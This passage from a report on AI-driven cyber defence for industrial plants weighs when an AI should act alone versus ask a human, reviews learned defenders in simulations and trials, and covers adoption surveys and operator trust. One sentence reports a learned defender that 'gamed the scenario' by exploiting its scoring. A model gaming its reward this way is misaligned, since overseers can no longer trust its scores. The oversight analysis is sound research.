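Acting alone is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − r)F from both sides leaves

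(1 − p)rF < p[(1 − m)W + mL].

The left side is the damage a reviewer would prevent by catching false alarms, and the right side is the damage from real attacks that the review would allow by delaying the response or wrongly rejecting it.

In this example, an alert has p = 0.2, like the one with a second sign of attack. The proposed response is to isolate an operator station, which costs F = 200,000 dollars in lost production if the alert is false. The reviewer catches 90% of false alarms (r = 0.9) and wrongly rejects 5% of real ones (m = 0.05). Waiting costs W = 50,000 dollars, and an unanswered attack costs L = 2,000,000 dollars.

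- The left side is 0.8 × 0.9 × 200,000 = 144,000.
- The right side is 0.2 × (0.95 × 50,000 + 0.05 × 2,000,000) = 29,500.

The AI should ask first because the review prevents far more damage than it allows. The expected cost per alert is 160,000 if the AI acts alone and 45,500 if it asks.

If the response were to end a remote session instead, a mistake might cost only 5,000. The left side would fall to 3,600 while the right side stayed at 29,500, so the AI should act. The same plant should therefore use different modes for different actions, even when the evidence is the same.

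Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even probability, above which acting alone is cheaper:

p = rF ÷ [rF + (1 − m)W + mL].

For F = 200,000, this is 180,000 ÷ 327,500, or about 55%. The table applies the formula to four response actions. The costs of a mistake are again assumed, and the other quantities are the same as in the example.

| Response action | Assumed cost of a mistake (F) | Act alone if p exceeds |
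|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | 500 | 0.3% |
| Ending a vendor's session | 5,000 | 3% |
| Isolating an operator station | 200,000 | 55% |
| Resetting a controller during production | 1,000,000 | 86% |

An ordinary alert from the base-rate example, where p is 1%, justifies only the extra logging. With p that low, even a session worth 5,000 is too valuable to cut without asking first.

Few plants have seen enough real attacks to estimate p from experience. Estimates of 1% and 20% lead to the same decision for the operator station, because both are well below its 55% threshold, but they lead to different decisions for the vendor's session, where the threshold is 3%.

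The cost of delay, W, can also reverse the answer. In the main example, acting alone becomes cheaper once W exceeds about 650,000, roughly a third of the loss from an unanswered attack. W depends on how fast attacks unfold, which is disputed. If attackers could do all their damage before the review ended, W would equal L, the right side would rise to 400,000, and the AI should isolate the station at once. If the intruder still had weeks of preparation ahead, W would be close to zero.

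The result also depends on how well the reviewer catches the AI's errors, which has to be measured. With the other figures unchanged, a reviewer who catches fewer than about 18% of the false alarms is not worth waiting for. But someone who approves nearly everything would probably also reject fewer real alerts. If they rejected none (m = 0), the threshold would fall to about 6%, so even a rather passive reviewer could be worth asking when a mistake is this expensive.

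The calculation for veto mode also requires the chance that someone reacts before the countdown ends. Suppose this chance is one half, and the short delay costs 5,000 if the attack is real. Isolating the operator station in veto mode then has an expected cost of about 99,000, between asking (45,500) and acting alone (160,000). If a full review were slow enough to make W = 1,000,000, asking would cost 226,000 and veto mode would have the lowest expected cost of the three. The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of one half. Kang and colleagues propose estimating this chance from records of how quickly people acknowledged past alerts, whether the override channel was available and who was on call.

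### What the rule leaves out

A response that costs 200,000 every time has the same expected cost as one that costs nothing 999 times in 1,000 and 200 million once. A rule based on expected cost treats them alike, although the second could bankrupt the owner. Nobody has enough data to tell a one-in-a-thousand disaster from a one-in-ten-thousand one. Rare disasters can follow from a mistaken shutdown or from an attack that nobody stopped, so leaving them out of the comparison does not consistently favour either acting automatically or asking first.

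The rule also leaves out the reviewer's time. Reviewing ten alerts a day at 45 minutes each would take seven and a half hours, nearly a full shift, to find one real attack every ten days. A plant could add the cost of a review to the right side, which would favour acting without asking for low-cost, frequent responses. The larger effect may be on r, since a person who has rejected 100 false alarms in a row may read the next alert less carefully.

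Errors can be correlated as well. The calculation covers one alert at one site, but a water company may run the same software at a hundred pumping stations. If a faulty update makes all hundred isolate their controllers on the same night, the damage could be more than a hundred times F, because the company has repair crews for only a few stations. The AI and its reviewer may also make the same mistake. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary is least likely to catch the errors that the summary makes convincing, so an r measured on easy cases will be too high for hard ones.

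The rule does not fit a response that an intruder provokes. An intruder is present, so the alert is real in that sense, but the response causes the harm the intruder wanted. An average value of F is also misleading here, because the intruder will wait for a night when F is far above average.

Finally, the rule includes only money, but a wrong response can also hurt people. During the CrowdStrike outage, hospitals cancelled surgeries and 911 emergency call centres were down for several hours, according to Communications of the ACM. If a plant added a sum for injuries to F, a large enough saving elsewhere could justify injuring people, which conflicts with NIST's position that a security measure must not impair safety. The plant can instead first bar the AI from taking any action alone that could endanger someone, then apply the rule only to the remaining actions. At the waterworks, the AI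 would then need approval to reset the dosing PLC even if it were 99% certain. But an attack on the dosing program could also injure people, so the plant would need another way to stop an overdose quickly, such as a separate safety system with its own chlorine sensor.

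## How well do learned defenders perform when they may act?

The expected-cost rule treats every alert as a separate decision, but an intrusion requires a series of them. Resetting a computer now changes where the attacker goes next, and waiting half a minute may bring better evidence. Even for Booker and Musman's four-computer network, the best strategy could be very complicated. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which software (the agent) develops a strategy by practising against simulated attacks. The agent tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that score well.

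Agents trained in this way have outperformed fixed rules in several simulated control networks. There is much less evidence from physical equipment, and little of it concerns how the agents' responses affect an industrial process.

### How an agent learns when to respond

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent trained at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, to defend a small water plant. The plant has three supervisory hosts (two operator stations and an engineering workstation), two PLCs and two tanks. The attacker starts with a foothold in the office network and wants to tamper with the tanks.

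Le and Stadler describe the agent's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the latest actions. "Partially observable" means the agent cannot see the state directly.

The hidden state is the attacker's progress. Each host is undiscovered, discovered, scanned, exploited or inspected, and "inspected" means the attacker has learned from it how to control the PLCs. Each tank's process is either normal or corrupted. Combining these host and process conditions with the attacker's latest action gives 7,500 possible states.

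The agent observes six packet counts every 30 seconds. One covers traffic between the parts of the network, and the others cover the three hosts and two PLCs. The counts are noisy because ordinary work also produces packets.

From the counts, the agent forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. At every step it first predicts how the state may have changed, then raises the probability of the states that fit the new counts and lowers the rest. If b is the old belief, b′ the new one, d the agent's last action and o the new counts, the update is

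b′(s) = Z(o | s, d) × Σ T(s | s₀, d) b(s₀) ÷ η.

T is the probability of moving from an old state s₀ to state s, and the sum covers all old states. Z is the probability of seeing these counts in state s, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the predicted chance that the attacker controls the workstation is 10%, and the new counts are nine times as likely if the attacker controls it as if not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, so the new belief is 50%.

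The agent can then wait, reset one host, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and gives it new credentials and a new network address. This removes the attacker's access but can briefly interrupt operations. Every condition and action has a cost:

| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Host undiscovered or discovered | 0 |
| Host scanned | 0.2 |
| Host exploited | 1.5 |
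| Host inspected | 3.5 |
| Process corrupted | 10 |
| Resetting one host | 2 |
| Resetting one process | 3 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |

The agent receives a penalty every 30 seconds while a condition lasts, and another for each reset. The penalty values express priorities and are not measured losses.

A policy is a rule that turns the belief into an action. A simple policy would reset a host whenever the expected penalty for its present condition exceeds the penalty for a reset. If a host is exploited with probability 40% and inspected with probability 50%, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.35. This exceeds the reset penalty of 2, so the agent resets the host. But under the same rule, the agent would not reset a host that the attacker has certainly exploited, because 1.5 is less than 2. The rule includes only the penalty for the next half-minute, although an exploited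 host can soon lead to a corrupted tank.

Training produces a policy that accounts for longer-term consequences. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, runs the current policy in a simulator and adjusts it slightly towards the actions that led to lower total costs. An episode has 100 steps, or 50 minutes of plant time. One training run contained 5 million steps, which would take almost five years in real time, but the agents learned effective policies in about an hour on a laptop processor. They could not be trained on a live plant, because they learn partly from their own needless resets and somebody would have to keep attacking it.

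### Nearly as good as full visibility

To make the simulated packet counts realistic, Le and Stadler built a replica of the network from software containers, which exchange real traffic without physical equipment. They attacked it for 14 days and recorded the traffic in 40,000 periods of 30 seconds. They then trained the agents in the simulator and tested them in the replica against three kinds of attacker. The opportunistic attacker took the shortest path to the tanks, the explorative one studied the network first, and the adaptive one avoided components that the defender had recently reset. Each agent faced each attacker in 20 episodes.

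The best agent formed its belief about the hidden state from 500 guesses that it kept updating. Against all three attackers, its costs were lower than those of agents that saw only recent packet counts, and close to those of an agent that could see the true state. It also consistently beat a threshold rule like the one above in the simulator. Agents given the last four sets of counts tended to do worse than agents given only the latest, so a longer record was not a substitute for the belief.

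According to Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, the agent updates its guesses with a model that includes how the attacker behaves. A plant's defender would not have that information. The traffic model is also cruder than the formula requires. Measuring how traffic counts vary with every combination of state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million observations, so Le and Stadler made the counts depend only on the attacker's current action. As a result, an intruder waiting on a workstation produces the same traffic in the simulator as no intruder.

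The attacks were also very fast. The attacker acts every 30 seconds and needs only five successful steps to corrupt a tank: find the hosts, scan one, exploit it, inspect it and tamper with the process. That takes two and a half minutes, compared with 16 minutes for Booz Allen's run, and leaves no time to telephone the control room before responding.

The costs also encourage the agent to act. Resetting a process costs less than a third as much as leaving it corrupted for half a minute. In the earlier waterworks example, by contrast, a mistaken controller reset during production cost half as much as an entire unanswered attack. A policy trained on the KTH costs could reset far too readily in a plant that needs a day to restart. Engineers could retrain the agent with their own costs, but the published results would not apply to the new policy.

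Le and Stadler did not model operational safety, but they plan to add it. Their model records only whether a tank's process is normal or corrupted, so resetting the process carries a penalty of 3 whether the tank is half full or about to overflow. The agent therefore cannot learn that a reset is dangerous at some moments.

Help Net Security suggests that plants could use the belief without the learned policy. An advisory console could show operators the probability that an intruder has exploited each machine, and this would not require reinforcement learning.

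### Fewer completed attacks in a simulated factory

Responses milder than resets can also stop attacks, at least in simulation. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) models a manufacturer with 120 employees and 74 OT devices, including 12 PLCs. The attacker uses AI to write a convincing message about a firmware update, steals an engineer's credentials, logs in remotely and tries to load an unauthorised program into a PLC.

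Ghanem's system, ADS-OT, also maintains a belief and a learned policy. Its usual actions are deeper logging, stronger authentication, decoy files and closer checks on commands to the PLCs. A safety shield, a fixed check independent of the learned policy, blocks any action that would break a hard constraint.

Ghanem compared four strategies over 1,000 simulated attack episodes. The first, a static baseline, used the factory's existing controls. The second added monitoring at the remote-access gateway and the engineering workstation. The third, rule-based adaptation, tightened security whenever a signal crossed a threshold. The fourth, ADS-OT, chose its responses based on the combined belief.

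| Strategy | Attacks completed | Mean time to detection | Mean time to containment | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static baseline | 24.7% | 196 min | 310 min | 9 |
| Static risk-based controls | 13.1% | 134 min | 220 min | 13 |
| Rule-based adaptation | 7.1% | 86 min | 145 min | 22 |
| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 51 min | 90 min | 11 |

Both adaptive strategies stopped most attacks before they affected the industrial process, but ADS-OT let through fewer than half as many as the threshold rules did and raised half as many false positives. Ghanem attributes the difference to ADS-OT's combining of weak signals. For example, an unusual login is not very concerning unless engineering software then runs on an unscheduled workstation. The threshold rules reacted to each signal separately, so harmless events triggered them more often.

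On average, ADS-OT detected attacks 145 minutes sooner than the static baseline and contained them 220 minutes sooner, so earlier detection accounts for roughly two-thirds of the time saved. The split is approximate because the detection average covers only episodes in which the attack was detected, and the containment average only those in which it was contained. An AI in advisory mode could provide much of the earlier detection, provided it may increase logging or somebody promptly does so on its advice.

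The simulation did not test unrestricted autonomy. All four strategies needed approval to block critical traffic, and none could change the safety logic. The results do not separate the actions that ADS-OT took alone from those that a person approved, so they cannot show how much its authority to act contributed. Ghanem describes the system as decision support and controlled automation, and recommends advisory mode for plants with less mature security.

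The containment time also depends on how fast the simulated attacker moves. Ninety minutes was usually soon enough in this factory but would have been far too late in Booz Allen's 16-minute run.

Ghanem calls the factory illustrative. The simulation assumes that the gateway and workstation provide reliable data and that the policy was trained on representative attacks. Running 1,000 episodes makes the averages more precise, but it cannot correct an unrealistic assumption that every episode shares. Ghanem proposes testing the system next in live OT cyber ranges (networks built for practising attack and defence) and in digital twins (detailed software models of plants).

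### Warship controls, a robot and a drone

Some learned defenders have already run outside simulators. Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which ended in March 2025. The programme aimed for "full auto" defence of military platforms, which often have no security specialist aboard. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the development work. According to its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), the programme commissioned more than 100 projects and spent over £20 million on research.

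BMT, another engineering consultancy, trained several agents in a simulator to work together to defend the system that controls a warship's machinery, such as propulsion and chilled water. The agents could contain an infection, remove it or restore the affected machine. The programme's white paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), reports that they found winning strategies more than 95% of the time when they received only 75% of the alerts. They could still succeed when each action had only a 50% chance of working. In one case two agents divided the work without being told to, one mostly containing infections and the other removing them.

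In slides for a talk with the same title, Miles and Farmer report that agents struggled in harder scenarios, where alerts arrived late, false alarms were uncertain and actions might fail. Performance improved greatly when training moved from easy cases to hard ones and when the software ruled out unsuitable actions in advance.

The team then moved to a Dstl test system that stands in for a real ship's controls, with PLCs, operator screens and their software. The agents had learned abstract actions such as "contain", so a software layer translated these into real commands and converted real data into the form the agents expected. In early 2025 Frazer-Nash announced that the first trained agents were running on the system, which it believed was a world first for military control systems. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) later called it a world-first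 demonstration. Neither publication includes a success rate or any account of how the responses affected the machinery. The demonstration is good evidence that engineers can connect a learned agent to real controllers, but it provides little evidence of how well the agent would defend them.

A smaller trial tested VIRA, an agent that the security company Exalens trained to give "cyber first aid", containing an attack until an expert can take over. The test set-up combined a mobile robot, sensors, servers and laptops. During a real attack, VIRA blocked the specific connections that the attacker was using and left the machines on the network. According to the white paper, its responses were suitable at all three stages of the example attack and comparable to those of a human defender. Miles and Farmer report a recovery time of under one second in a denial-of-service attack, which overloads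 a machine with requests. Frazer-Nash and Exalens later installed the agent on a drone system, and the first field trials showed that the integration worked.

These trials support autonomy for narrow, reversible responses on equipment with no expert nearby. They are less relevant to a staffed chemical plant, where blocking a connection might interrupt a repair and someone can check whether it would.

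A high score can also be misleading. In one of the programme's early simulations, a learned agent competed with a rule-based defender designed with an expert who had more than ten years' experience. The learned agent did better in about half the cases, but Miles and Farmer note that it "gamed the scenario", meaning it exploited the scoring. A plant could have the same problem if it left a penalty out of the table. If training doesn't penalise the loss of an operator station, the agent has no incentive to avoid isolating one.

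### What changes in a live plant

The most important difference may be that a plant is rarely under attack. In the KTH experiment, an attacker is active in every 50-minute episode, so the results measure how well the agent responds to attacks but not how often it would reset a healthy machine during a quiet year. At the base rates in the waterworks example, needless resets could do more harm than the attacks. The false positives Ghanem reports are harmless events sent to an analyst, not mistaken actions. A useful trial would run the agent for months of ordinary operation, including maintenance nights, with its commands recorded but not executed.

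The physical process creates a second difference. *BALLAST* (2026) tests a learned defence that keeps changing the network's configuration to confuse attackers, using a simulated water-treatment plant in which a pump regulates acidity by adding chemicals. The defence did not account for the process, so some of its changes came while an actuator was switching. Each time, the actuator stayed in its old position for a full controller cycle. There was no malicious command to stop at those moments, and the timing of the defence's own changes disturbed the plant.

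The KTH agent's resets raise a similar concern because they change a PLC's network address. In the replica, software passes the new address to the operator stations and the workstation. Ghanem warns that techniques routine on office networks, including changing addresses, can violate the assumptions of control systems that rely partly on predictable behaviour for safety. A fifteen-year-old controller may have the addresses of the devices it communicates with written into its program, so resetting one of them could break the connection until an engineer edits the address.

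Resets in the KTH model take effect immediately, but real actions such as closing a valve take time, which limits the benefit of a fast decision. *RISK* (2026) examines what happens when recovery comes too late. It used real PLCs to control a miniature factory and simulations of a chemical plant and a waterworks. After an attack was detected, an automated agent began recovery using preset triggers rather than a learned policy. The study searched for cases in which the process had by then gone too far to recover, and ran them with real controllers to check that the failures still occurred.

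Simulators are starting to include such delays. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) presents a training environment that covers office and OT networks, with noisy security logs and actions that take time to complete. An agent trained there could at least learn to start slow responses earlier.

A learned defender's performance also depends on the network's size and layout. The largest network that the ARCD agents had successfully defended by August 2024 had about 20 machines, whereas real networks can have thousands. Early results for another method were more encouraging, with agents trained on 9 machines winning 88.4% of the time on a network of 50. Dudman and Bull (2025) observe in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that many learned defenders need retraining when a network's size or layout changes, and propose a design that avoids this. Control networks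 change less often than office networks, so the problem is milder there, but a plant that adds a production line would still have to retest its agent.

Finally, a real attacker can study the defender. BAE Systems tested this on the winner of a public competition for learned cyber defenders. The winner was highly exploitable when the competition's attackers changed their strategy, according to Frazer-Nash's newsletter. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports that trained defenders beat hand-made ones, but their performance dropped significantly when they faced trained attackers. In a later BAE Systems project, training against such attackers made the defenders harder to exploit. The three KTH attackers, including the adaptive one, follow fixed strategies and do not learn the agent's weaknesses.

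Defenders built on general language models need less of this training but have their own limits. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested such defenders without human involvement and found that their effectiveness depended on the scenario and the quality of their actions, not just on having a defender present. The AI attackers were noisier than their instructions required, so the tests probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a careful intruder. Some agents also stopped during long sessions to wait for instructions, which would be a problem at an unstaffed pumping station.

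The method of combining weak signals into a belief therefore transfers best to a live plant, along with mild responses such as extra logging. The percentages do not transfer, and neither does a policy for resetting controllers that was not trained on the plant's own process, costs and maintenance.

### The missing comparison

The KTH experiment and Ghanem's simulation each compared different decision methods. Neither ran the same agent in both advisory and autonomous mode, so they don't show whether human review would have made the agent perform better or worse. No direct comparison of the two modes in an industrial network seems to exist yet.

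*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) comes closest in design because it allows a comparison between people with AI support and an AI that acts. Four kinds of defender face the same learned attacker in a 40-round game on a six-node network. Some people play guided only by their score, while others also see a model's forecasts of what may happen next. Two automated defenders play alone, one using the same kind of forecasting model. However, the people with AI support receive forecasts rather than recommended actions. The players also have no industrial process to protect and no colleague who could tell them, for example, that a pump is failing.

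*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) gave the same response task to learned agents and to five people with experience of analysing logs. Three people faced one type of attacker and two faced another, which is too few to establish how people perform. They also did the task themselves rather than reviewing the agents' recommendations. ARCD built a console for military users to manage agents at different levels of autonomy, but Frazer-Nash describes the console's purpose as exploring trust and adoption, not measuring which level stops more attacks.

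The KTH set-up could support the missing experiment, since Le and Stadler have released their code. Researchers could hold each reset until a simulated reviewer approves it, then vary the delay and the reviewer's error rate. The present settings would strongly favour autonomy. A five-minute review lasts ten steps, during which one corrupted tank adds a penalty of 100, while a needless reset of its process adds only 3. A 45-minute review would take up 90 of the episode's 100 steps. A fair test would also need slower attackers, long periods without any attack, and reset penalties that reflect the losses a reset causes in a real plant. Le and Stadler plan to move to an industrial testbed with a partner and to add safety constraints, which would supply some of those conditions.

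## Which modes do plants use today, and how does operators' trust decide it?

Plant owners have had to choose between advisory and autonomous defence without a direct comparison of the two. Surveys from 2026 suggest that many owners use AI to look for attacks but few let it respond alone. Security vendors published or sponsored these surveys, and the figures for "autonomous" AI include software that has no authority over the plant.

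### What the adoption figures count

According to the Azerbaijani news agency Trend, Honeywell's 2026 OT Cybersecurity Benchmark Report found that 72% of respondents use AI to detect threats, 68% use it for continuous monitoring and 59% use it to keep track of the equipment on their networks. Honeywell makes industrial control systems and sells security products for them. Fewer respondents described the AI as autonomous or agentic, meaning that it chooses and carries out steps by itself: 23% each for detection and monitoring, and 19% for tracking equipment. If all these percentages refer to the same group, about a third of those who use AI for detection let it work autonomously.

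Detection, monitoring and inventory belong to the first two stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model, gathering and analysing information. An AI can do this work day and night without a person and still be unable to close a connection, so it does not follow that a third let it respond to attacks.

Takepoint Research, an analyst firm for industrial cybersecurity, ran another survey in 2026. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which both sell OT security products, sponsored it alongside the trade publication Industrial Cyber. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) (ICS stands for industrial control systems) reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several functions. Agentic AI was in production at 5.0% of respondents' companies and in a pilot or proof of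 concept at another 16.2%.

Takepoint Research's questionnaire, *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026), defines agentic or autonomous AI as AI that "can take actions without step-by-step human instruction". This definition covers both an agent that searches logs and drafts an incident report and one that isolates a controller, so the share of respondents whose AI responds to attacks on its own is probably below 5%. Takepoint also offered participants early access to the results and to an event about AI in OT, which may have attracted people already interested in the subject. It told them that the survey had no vendor agenda, although two vendors sponsored it.

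Takepoint's survey found that 33.8% of respondents used AI for threat detection, while Honeywell's found 72%, about twice the share. Different samples could explain the gap. Different wording could too, since someone whose monitoring product contains a machine-learning feature might answer yes to one question and no to another. Neither Trend's article nor the Nozomi press release gives the number of respondents, and both percentages are weak evidence about plants in general.

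Darktrace, another vendor, asked about authority more directly in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), which covers security teams in all kinds of organisations. Of these teams, 67% used agentic AI, but only 14% let AI take some actions against threats independently. Another 70% let AI act with human approval (approval mode), and 13% let it only make recommendations (advisory mode). The great majority therefore worked in one of these two consultative modes, including most of the teams with agentic AI. Plants are probably more cautious, given the damage a mistaken response can do there.

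Only 11.9% of Takepoint's respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or the continuity of operations. Bounded autonomy requires such a map, because the owner has to list the permitted actions and know what each could disturb. Most companies in the sample were therefore not ready for bounded autonomy, even if their staff trusted the AI.

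### One product with both modes

The same product can run in different modes. Darktrace sells a version of its software for OT that learns a network's normal traffic and can cut off traffic that departs from it. Cox-Robinson (2024), in *Three Ways AI Secures OT & ICS from Cyber Attacks*, a post for the company, explains that customers can choose either fully autonomous operation or "human confirmation mode" (approval mode) for a single device, a type of device or a subnet (a section of the network).

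At the waterworks, the owner could let the software act alone on the remote-access server and require confirmation for any action near the dosing PLC. The software cuts only the suspicious connection and leaves the device running, much as VIRA did in the robot trial. Cox-Robinson argues that this reduces downtime, but the post contains no measurements.

Choosing devices supplies only the list of assets for bounded autonomy, so the owner would still have to set the permitted actions and conditions.

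### Eighteen interviews about alarms

The surveys show roughly how plants use AI but give few reasons. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) looked for reasons through 18 semi-structured interviews with practitioners who work on protecting these systems. They started from the observation that AI can detect attacks on industrial processes but plants seldom use it. Honeywell's 72% seems to contradict this, which may partly be because they study AI that analyses sensor readings and valve positions, whereas many commercial products analyse network traffic.

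The interviewees included engineers, vendors and consultants, according to the team's earlier poster, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*. From the interviews, the researchers reconstructed a common way of handling alarms:

1. Before an incident, staff set up the detection system and decide what should raise an alarm.
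2. During an incident, they diagnose the alarm and coordinate the operators' response.
3. Afterwards, they analyse the recorded alarms and improve the rules.

Most AI for this field detects anomalies, which is the first stage, but the practitioners often struggled with the later tasks, especially diagnosis. An alarm for an abnormal chlorine level at the waterworks may be caused by a worn sensor, a sticking valve or an intruder. Depending on the cause, the operator would recalibrate the sensor, send someone to the valve or call the security team. A detector that reports only the anomaly leaves the operator to find the cause. Fung and colleagues therefore propose building AI that helps people diagnose alarms and tidy up alarm rules. It can do both in advisory mode.

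The interviews also identified several barriers to AI. Many plants collect too little data, and without stored, detailed sensor readings a plant can neither train nor test a detector. Practitioners had little trust in vendors' technology. The poster also lists regulatory requirements and limited technical capability as barriers. To make the tools more useful and better trusted, the researchers recommend interactive pilot projects that show practitioners how a model works.

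Eighteen interviews are too few to establish how common each reason is. The paper's subtitle refers to the operators' perspective, but vendors and consultants may see alarms differently from the people on shift. The interviews concerned alarms rather than automatic responses, so they do not show what would persuade a plant to let an AI close connections. But trust was already low in software that only raises alarms, and an AI with authority to act would presumably need more. Trust alone would not be enough either, since a plant without data could not use the AI.

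Detection tools designed for offices may add to the scepticism. In *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) carried out two studies with 52 security professionals working on industrial control systems. The participants described being overloaded with alerts and becoming desensitised to them. They also found that indicators of compromise, the traces IT teams use to recognise known attacks, suited plants poorly.

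### What trust rests on

Automation researchers define trust as an expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by relying on the system. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) sorts the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the system has done and how reliably. At the waterworks, this would include how many of the AI's alerts turned out to be real. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. An operator who knows that the AI analyses network traffic but has no record of phone calls can tell when to doubt it. Purpose is what the designers built the system to do. If they built it to stop intruders as fast as possible, its purpose only partly matches the goal of an operator who has to keep the water flowing.

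The classic evidence that trust affects operators' use of automation comes from simulated process plants. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave two pumps and a heater to automatic controllers or work them by hand. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust after each run. Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually, because each rating depended on earlier trust as well as on how the plant had just performed.

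In a second experiment, *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), Lee and Moray also asked participants how confident they were in their own manual control. People generally used the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took over by hand when the reverse was true. Some also had a personal bias towards manual control. Put roughly, a person hands over a task when

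T − S > B,

where T is trust in the automation, S is self-confidence and B is the bias towards doing the task oneself.

Suppose the operator at the waterworks rates the AI at 6 out of 10 for recognising intruders and themselves at 3. For judging whether the plant can safely lose a connection, they rate the AI at 4 and themselves at 9. With a bias of 1, the operator hands over recognition, because 6 − 3 is more than 1, and keeps the response, because 4 − 9 is less than 1. The result is advisory mode. A security analyst who knows little about dosing pumps but has closed hundreds of sessions might give different ratings and prefer autonomy.

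*Trust in Automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two more experiments with a simulated plant. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component. Participants used the automation they trusted and monitored it less, so excessive trust can let errors through.

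These results suggest that a false alert damages trust even if nobody acts on it and production never stops. They also suggest a risk in buying detection, extra logging and response as one package, because people annoyed by the detector could turn against the logging too.

The participants who ran the pasteuriser saw within minutes whether the automation was working. Operators defending a plant usually can't judge an AI that quickly, because attacks on most plants are rare. At the base rate assumed for the waterworks, they see about 100 false alerts for every real one, and if nobody attacks the plant for years, they see only false ones. Their trust may then fall even if the AI would catch every intruder. Operators may also come to trust a detector that misses attacks, if it raises few alerts.

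The participants could also switch between manual and automatic control whenever they liked. In a plant, a manager or supplier may set the security software's mode, in which case the operator's trust affects the choice only if someone consults the operator or the operator finds a way round the software.

### Justified distrust and disuse

Low trust is a mistake only when it leads people to reject automation that would have served them well, which researchers call disuse. Whether a refusal counts as disuse depends on the action as well as the AI, as the earlier cost figures show. For an alert with a 20% chance of being real, asking before isolating the operator station saves an average of 114,500 dollars compared with letting the AI act, while asking before ending a vendor's session costs an average of 25,900 dollars more. An operator who refuses to let the AI do either is justified in the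 first case but is disusing it in the second. An operator with calibrated trust would make the AI ask before isolating the station but let it end the session on its own.

Buyers often have good reason for distrust because they cannot find out how a detector performs. Vendors can tune it to different measures of success, and the choice affects whether it catches subtle attacks or raises too many false alerts. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* notes that plant operators cannot tell which measure a vendor chose. The article also describes a test of a detector based on a large language model, using data from a water-treatment system. A 96-gigabyte computer did not have enough memory to run it on the whole process. On separate parts of the process, it raised almost constant alerts, with one partial exception, and its reasoning was too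 opaque to show why, so an operator would have been right not to rely on it.

Missing context is another good reason for distrust. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a 2026 interview study of staff in security operations centres, describes large encrypted transfers at night that had every sign of data theft but were scheduled backups. One participant said that a language model without extra information "does not know in which environment the alarm occurred". The dosing vendor's phone call about the failing pump is the same kind of information. Another participant doubted that security centres could supply a model with the right data. A better average score would not remove this distrust, because it concerns process rather than performance.

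Microsoft's cloud networks may offer an example of the opposite mistake. Malik (2026), in *From Reactive to Autonomous*, describes an 18-month move from partly automated repair of network faults to AI that resolves many of them alone, and ranks lack of trust as the hardest barrier. During the advisory phase, 94% of the AI's recommendations were accurate, but permission for it to act was still hard to get. Once it had permission, it resolved 96.6% of the incidents in its permitted categories without human intervention, and their average resolution time fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes. It caused no incidents of the two most serious kinds.

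The reluctance looks like disuse in hindsight, but one of the six wrong recommendations in every hundred could have been disastrous, and nobody could be sure of their effects beforehand. The programme Malik describes was also at the author's own employer, and it dealt with faults rather than attackers who try to provoke a bad response.

Malik observes that organisations treat a person's error as a lesson but an AI's error as a failure of the whole system, and that they focus on the worst the AI could do instead of its expected value. Judging errors by this double standard leads to disuse if the AI makes fewer or less serious mistakes than the people it would replace. Focusing on the worst case is easier to defend in a plant, where an average can hide a rare fatal accident.

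A single incident rarely shows which kind of distrust was involved. In 2013 the US retailer Target had a security product that could delete malware automatically, but its security staff had disabled that function. The product raised a high-risk alarm about malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card data, but the theft went ahead. Automatic deletion might have prevented it. However, we can't judge whether Target was wrong to disable the function without also knowing how many harmless files it would have deleted in an ordinary year.

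### Managers, analysts and process operators

People in different jobs report different levels of autonomy. These are Darktrace's figures for organisations in general:

| Role | AI only recommends | AI acts with approval | AI can act independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief information security officers | 5% | 75% | 18% |
| IT managers | 12% | 71% | 15% |
| Security architects | 25% | 61% | 9% |
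| Threat analysts | 27% | 58% | 9% |

Executives were twice as likely as analysts to report that their AI could act independently, and analysts were more than five times as likely as executives to report that it only made recommendations. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their deployed technology is, while analysts are more realistic. The published figures do not pair executives with analysts from the same organisation, so real differences between employers could explain some of the gap.

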